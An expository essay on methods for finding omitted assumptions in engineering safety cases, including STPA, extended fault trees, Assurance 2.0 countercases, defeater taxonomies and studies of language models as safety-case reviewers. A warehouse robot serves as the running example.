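Nancy Leveson, the engineer who opposed making safety cases a basis for regulation, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues explain that STPA treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when a system does not adequately handle component failures, outside disturbances or harmful interactions between its parts. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) recommends a systems approach to safety engineering in general.

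The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. For the robot, one such state is moving towards an obstacle that is closer than its stopping distance.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to each part and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous if it is missing, if it is given at all, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it ends too soon or lasts too long.
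4. Work out how each dangerous case could arise, including cases where the command is right but does not have the intended effect.

In step 3, the reviewer asks what happens if the command to brake comes too late, and in step 4, what could delay it. That will probably lead them to ask what else runs on the processor. In step 4 they also ask how the robot could receive the command on time and still fail to slow down, which leads them to consider the floor. STPA therefore prompts reviewers to look for both omissions, but it does not add up their effects. Even a reviewer who listed both a damp floor and a fairly busy processor as causes would need the stopping-distance formula to discover that together they use up the margin.

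The result also depends on the diagram. If it shows the braking software as a single box and leaves out the processor and the cleaners, the reviewer has to think of the map program and the mop from general knowledge.

### Six variables between the obstacle and the brakes

A fault tree starts with a dangerous event and works backwards through the faults that could cause it. Engineers usually stop at the sensors, but Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues extend the tree into the environment, using a model that distinguishes six quantities. The first two are what the designers want to know and the effect they want to achieve. The next two are what the sensors can actually observe and what the brakes or motors can change. The last two are the software's input and output.

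Each link between these quantities needs a statement that it holds. For the robot, the chain might look like this:

| Link | Statement | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacle to what the sensor can observe | Every obstacle reflects the sensor's beam | A glass door |
| What the sensor can observe to software input | The sensor measures the reflection correctly | A dirty lens |
| Software input to brake command | The software sends the command within 0.2 s | A programming fault |
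| Brake command to braking force | The brakes apply their full force | Worn pads |
| Braking force to slower robot | The robot slows at 2 m/s² | A wet floor |

Designers who use the model find the wet floor directly, because they have to say why force on the wheels should slow the robot. The model is less helpful with the busy processor. It treats the third link as a requirement on the software, so an engineer may be satisfied after checking that the program does its 0.2 s of computing. The hazard analysis that goes with the model uses prompt words such as "late", but the chain has no separate place for the processor's other programs.

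Engineers then estimate how often each statement will be false and add these failures to the fault tree. If the total is too high, they change the design, for example by adding a sensor, and recalculate. Ulfat-Bunyadi and her co-authors tried this on a cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The conventional tree gave about 2 unintended braking events per million hours, while the extended tree gave about 202 events of unintended loss of speed over the same period.

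Two assumptions account for nearly all the difference: that the car's measured course shows which lane it is in, and that the position of the vehicle ahead shows which lane that vehicle is in. On a bend, either may be false, and the car may brake for a vehicle in the next lane. One of the authors chose all the failure rates from experience in the car industry, so the hundredfold increase is an informed guess. The example still shows that a few doubtful assumptions about the road can outweigh every hardware fault in the tree. The authors worked through this one example themselves, so it doesn't establish whether other engineers would find more false assumptions with the model than without it.

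### Making the case against the system

In eliminative argumentation, engineers write down the reasons why each claim might be false, then try to eliminate them with evidence or a change to the design. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* points out that the method does not guarantee that engineers will think of every relevant reason. Assurance 2.0, the method DeepMind's reviewers used, gives more guidance on where to look for them.

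Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, ask engineers to make each step of an argument deductive where possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims supporting it are. For instance, an argument that goes through a list of hazards also needs a claim, backed by evidence, that the list is complete. Engineers who cannot yet close a gap can insert a claim that something is missing, which stays in the safety case as a reminder.

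The robot's argument passes this test easily. If the sensor detects the obstacle 2 m away, the command follows within 0.2 s and the robot slows at 2 m/s², then the robot must stop in time. The problem is lower in the argument, in the evidence for the last two claims.

For evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely the results are with the claim true and with it false, as DeepMind's reviewers did. One measure they discuss is

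(P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c))

where c is the claim, e is the evidence and P stands for probability. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence and 0 for evidence that makes no difference. Suppose the claim is that the robot slows at 2 m/s² everywhere in the warehouse. A successful brake test on a dry floor has, say, a 99% chance if the claim is true. If the claim is false because some aisles are wet, the chance is still about 95%, and the measure comes to only 0.02. For a test on a freshly mopped floor, the figures might be 99% and 5%, which gives 0.90.

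Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against using numbers here. The exercise is useful because it makes reviewers imagine that a test has succeeded even though the claim is false. It also exposes a weakness in the timing evidence, because braking software tested alone will finish in 0.2 s whether or not the map program delays it in normal service.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend writing a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. Someone who has to argue that the robot will hit something has a good reason to look up the cleaning rota and the list of programs on the processor. They see this as a defence against confirmation bias, which is plausible, but their paper argues for the method without testing it. The DeepMind review produced three countercases and some important findings, but Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, and no second team reviewed the same case by another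 method.

### A list of doubts and a card for each

Reviewers can also start from doubts, or defeaters, that other people have raised. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched two decades of publications and found that many safety cases included no defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including some of their own work on small drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven categories: faulty logic, operating context, evidence, requirements, system structure, deliberate attack and uncertainty.

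Three of their drone examples have close equivalents for the robot:

| Category | Doubt about the drone | Doubt about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | Strong wind drains the battery | The floor is wet |
| Evidence | Tests of the maximum wind speed left out turbulence | Brake tests left out wet floors |
| System structure | One electrical fault causes several failures | The map and braking programs share a processor |

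A reviewer with this list would very likely think of the floor, but would need more imagination to think of the connection to the processor. The uncertainty category also includes "unknown unknowns", which is useful as a reminder that they exist but too general for a reviewer to check. Gohar and colleagues warn that people who rely on fixed categories may become less inventive. They tried the list on their own drone safety case and left tests with other users for later.

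The group next proposed a standard form for recording each doubt, having noticed that several published defeaters amounted to little more than "unless it doesn't work". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws 16 criteria from 46 papers and arranges the form around six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how.

On a card for the robot, the target would be the braking claim and the reason for doubt would be the dry-floor tests. The place and time would be aisle four at noon, and the contributors would include a cleaner. Under "how", the engineers might limit the robot to 1.8 m/s while the floor is wet, since it can then stop in 1.98 m. The card also has a field for the remaining risk. To fill it in honestly, the engineers would need to record that the new limit assumes a reaction time of 0.2 s, and that the robot would still need 2.7 m to stop if the processor were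 busy. A card about the floor could therefore lead its author to the second omission, the reaction time, but someone has to notice the first omission before starting the card.

Gohar and colleagues demonstrated the cards on a drone and on a program built from DNA molecules, and published twelve more as examples. They have not yet studied how other people use the cards. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company documents many minor doubts to look thorough but leaves out the serious ones.

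### How much depends on one doubtful item

Some safety cases give a level of confidence for each piece of evidence, from which engineers can calculate their confidence in the main claim. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give the example of an algorithm that has passed some tests and has an unchecked proof. The engineers are 90% confident in the test results but rate the support they give at only 17%, since tests cover few of the possible inputs. They are 50% confident that the proof is right, and if it is, it settles the question. Either can support the claim alone, so their confidence that the algorithm is correct is

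1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1) ≈ 58%

Complete confidence in the test results would add less than one percentage point to the total. Raising confidence in the proof to 90% would bring the total to about 92%, so the engineers should have an expert check the proof.

This calculation misses weaknesses that different branches of the argument share. Hobbs and his co-authors began their work after someone discovered, too late, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, throughout the safety case. They therefore label each item of evidence with its author, approver, equipment and dates, and use a program to search for suspicious patterns. In their example, a railway safety case with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence, one person approved a 29-page report in under three hours. Treating all of that person's approvals as doubtful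 cut confidence in the main claim by about 68%. A check like this would have suited the Nimrod's safety case, which included unread reports.

For the robot, the method can only change confidence in evidence already in the case, so it cannot suggest a wet floor by itself. If the engineers had also recorded the conditions of each test, the program could report that every brake test took place on a dry floor and every timing test ran with no other software, and show how much of the case depends on those two conditions. But the floor is not among the eight kinds of label in the paper's example, and the paper acknowledges that the list of possible labels is endless. So far, the only demonstration of the method is that example, where adding the labels by hand was tedious.

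### Two reviewers and 45 fallacies

All of these methods depend on what reviewers notice, and a 2006 study gives some idea of how much that varies. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues chose three real safety cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the authors read them separately and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty. They then compared their findings and counted a fallacy only if both agreed that it was one.

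| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical gaps between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management across Europe | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Each reviewer missed about 40% of the fallacies that the two found between them. There were probably others that both missed, and the overlap between their findings allows a rough estimate of how many. B found 8 of the 27 fallacies that A found, or about 30%. If the 26 that B found were also about 30% of all the fallacies in the documents, the total would be about 88, and the two reviewers together would have missed nearly half.

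That figure is uncertain, partly because A stopped marking one repeated mistake after the first few instances while B marked them all, which reduced the overlap. Without that type of fallacy, the estimate is about 60, of which the pair found 29, so the proportion found hardly changes. The estimate is too high if the reviewers tend to notice different things, and too low if some fallacies are hard for anyone to see.

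Five of the 45 were omissions of key evidence, the type closest to an omitted assumption, and only one of the two reviewers noticed each of them. Both did notice that the air traffic case argued each region was safe without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

Greenwell and colleagues were studying the arguments rather than the reviewers, and two reviewers are too few to represent the profession. They counted almost only the comments they ended up accepting, so a useful false-alarm rate can't be calculated from their tallies. A stronger test would remove known assumptions from a safety case, then count how many a reviewer restores and how many unnecessary ones the reviewer adds. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki did something similar for software, using deliberately corrupted designs.

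### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read a long safety case in minutes, which makes them attractive for finding defeaters, a job that depends on having many ideas. *CoDefeater* (2024), by the four researchers who later wrote the defeater taxonomy, was an early test. It used two safety cases in which people had already identified defeaters. The case for a system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN had 103, and the case for small drones had 20. The researchers told a model to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the defeaters for each claim.

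With a list of known defeaters, evaluators can count how many a model misses. But a model that reproduces the whole list has only matched the people who wrote it, and a valid defeater that isn't on the list will look like a false alarm until someone examines it. In 2025, Gohar and colleagues called such tools promising but said they covered only certain types of defeater and tended to produce made-up content.

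*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) applies the same idea in practice, using GPT-4 to write 172 defeaters for parts of two safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the CERN system. In one, GPT-4 objected that the CERN case relied entirely on certain monitors and assumed that they would always give timely warning, an assumption a reviewer should question.

In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026), two safety experts graded each defeater on whether it was clear about what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they graded the reasons given in 75 cruise-control defeaters, they agreed on 42, slightly fewer than chance would predict.

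Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the grading and reported an average accuracy score of 0.84 out of 1. That score seems to count a grade as correct if it matches either expert, which is easy when the two disagree. Against one expert at a time, the program scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also graded more leniently than the experts, giving the top grade to 92% of the disputed defeaters, while they gave it to 55% and 68%. The grades measure how well GPT-4's defeaters were expressed, not how many important ones it missed.

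*LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on four existing safety and security cases. The models produced 960 reviews across different instructions and repeated runs. The researchers had no agreed list of the faults in these cases, so they could not calculate rates of misses or false alarms. Instead, one researcher graded every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

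The language models' reviews of safety cases were often informative, especially when the instructions set out the steps to follow. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged that a drug pump's safety case gave no evidence for its claim to prevent overdoses. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged the same gap but wrongly reported that a second claim, with the same label, also lacked support. Models also flagged documents that the safety case mentioned but that they had not been given. Their ratings of the cases' quality matched one another about as often as chance would predict.

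All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. Current models may well fabricate less and detect more, but they still need information about the place where the system will work. Almost any model could suggest that a warehouse floor might be wet, but it can't determine that the braking software shares a processor with a map program without the list of programs.

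It is also unclear what should count as a find. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) investigated whether the enthusiasm for language models in certification had any scientific basis. Rohlinger and colleagues cite a related objection by Graydon, that some of this research treats hazards and failures as defeaters when the term should mean flaws in an argument. A model that lists ways for a radar to fail has not necessarily found a flaw in the safety case, which may already deal with them. The distinction matters less for omitted environment assumptions. For example, "the floor may be wet" describes a hazard and also identifies a flaw in an argument that never mentions the floor.

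### Why no list can show that it is complete

To check whether a safety case states all its assumptions, a reviewer needs something to compare it with. In *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues make this point about contracts, which state what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. They check each contract against a fault tree. If the branch below a guarantee contains a cause that the contract's assumptions don't cover, either the contract or the tree needs correcting.

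Let N be the assumptions that a safety case needs, S the ones it states and L the ones on the reviewer's reference list. The comparison can reveal the needed assumptions that are in L but not in S. It cannot reveal

N \ (S ∪ L)

which means everything in N that is in neither S nor L. If the robot's analyst draws a fault tree with branches for the sensor, the software and the brakes, then writes a safety case from it, the two will match perfectly. Neither will mention the floor.

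Sljivo and colleagues met this problem in their own example, an aircraft braking system that has to respond within 10 ms. The fault tree gave them limits on the delays in the hydraulics, the control unit and the link between them, but not the assumptions that the software runs on a particular processor and is built with a particular compiler. They added those assumptions because they knew that an analysis of causes can easily omit them. They also assumed that the control unit's scheduler causes no delay, which is close to the assumption missing from the robot's analysis. Two of the researchers, Graydon and Bate, had already examined how safety cases misuse timing figures. An engineer without that background could have followed the same procedure and left these assumptions out.

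Every method here uses some kind of reference list, such as a control diagram, a chain of six quantities or a set of categories. Industry standards are also lists, built largely from experience. Rushby notes that aircraft software has an excellent record under a guideline with 71 objectives, but that rules based on past systems may not anticipate new hazards in unfamiliar ones.

### Making a shared omission less likely

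A second reviewer helps if that person's knowledge has different gaps. In Greenwell's study, adding reviewer B's findings to reviewer A's raised the total from 27 to 45. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, two team members each searched a separate branch of the argument for defeaters and then criticised the other's work. Reviewers from different companies can still have the same gaps. If both start from the developer's diagram of the robot, they will both miss whatever it leaves out. Talking to a cleaner who works near the robot could reveal a missing assumption about the floor.

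Sljivo and colleagues recommend combining several analyses, since each can supply assumptions that the others lack. A physical test can go further because it doesn't require engineers to list possible causes first. If they test the robot's brakes in the working warehouse during a normal shift, with all its software running, they may see a long stopping distance before anyone has thought of an explanation.

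Designers can also reduce the number of assumptions they need. In the aircraft example, a simple independent timer applies the emergency brake if no braking command has arrived within 9 ms, so the system meets its deadline whatever delayed the command. A separate timer on the robot could apply the brakes whenever the software takes longer than 0.4 s to check for obstacles. On a dry floor, the robot would then stop within 1.8 m even if nobody had considered the cause of the delay, but the timer does not solve the problem of a wet floor. It also assumes that the busy processor cannot delay the timer too, though engineers can check that much more easily than they can list every possible cause of delay.

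Monitoring in use can catch assumptions that reviewers miss, as it did with some of Waymo's faults. The robot could compare each stop from full speed with the predicted 1.4 m and send an alert if the robot needed more than 1.5 m. Either a damp floor or a fairly busy processor would trigger the alert while the robot could still stop in time, perhaps weeks before the two happened together. The engineers would have to choose the measuring instrument with care, because a robot that counted wheel turns would underestimate the distance if its wheels locked and slid on the wet floor.
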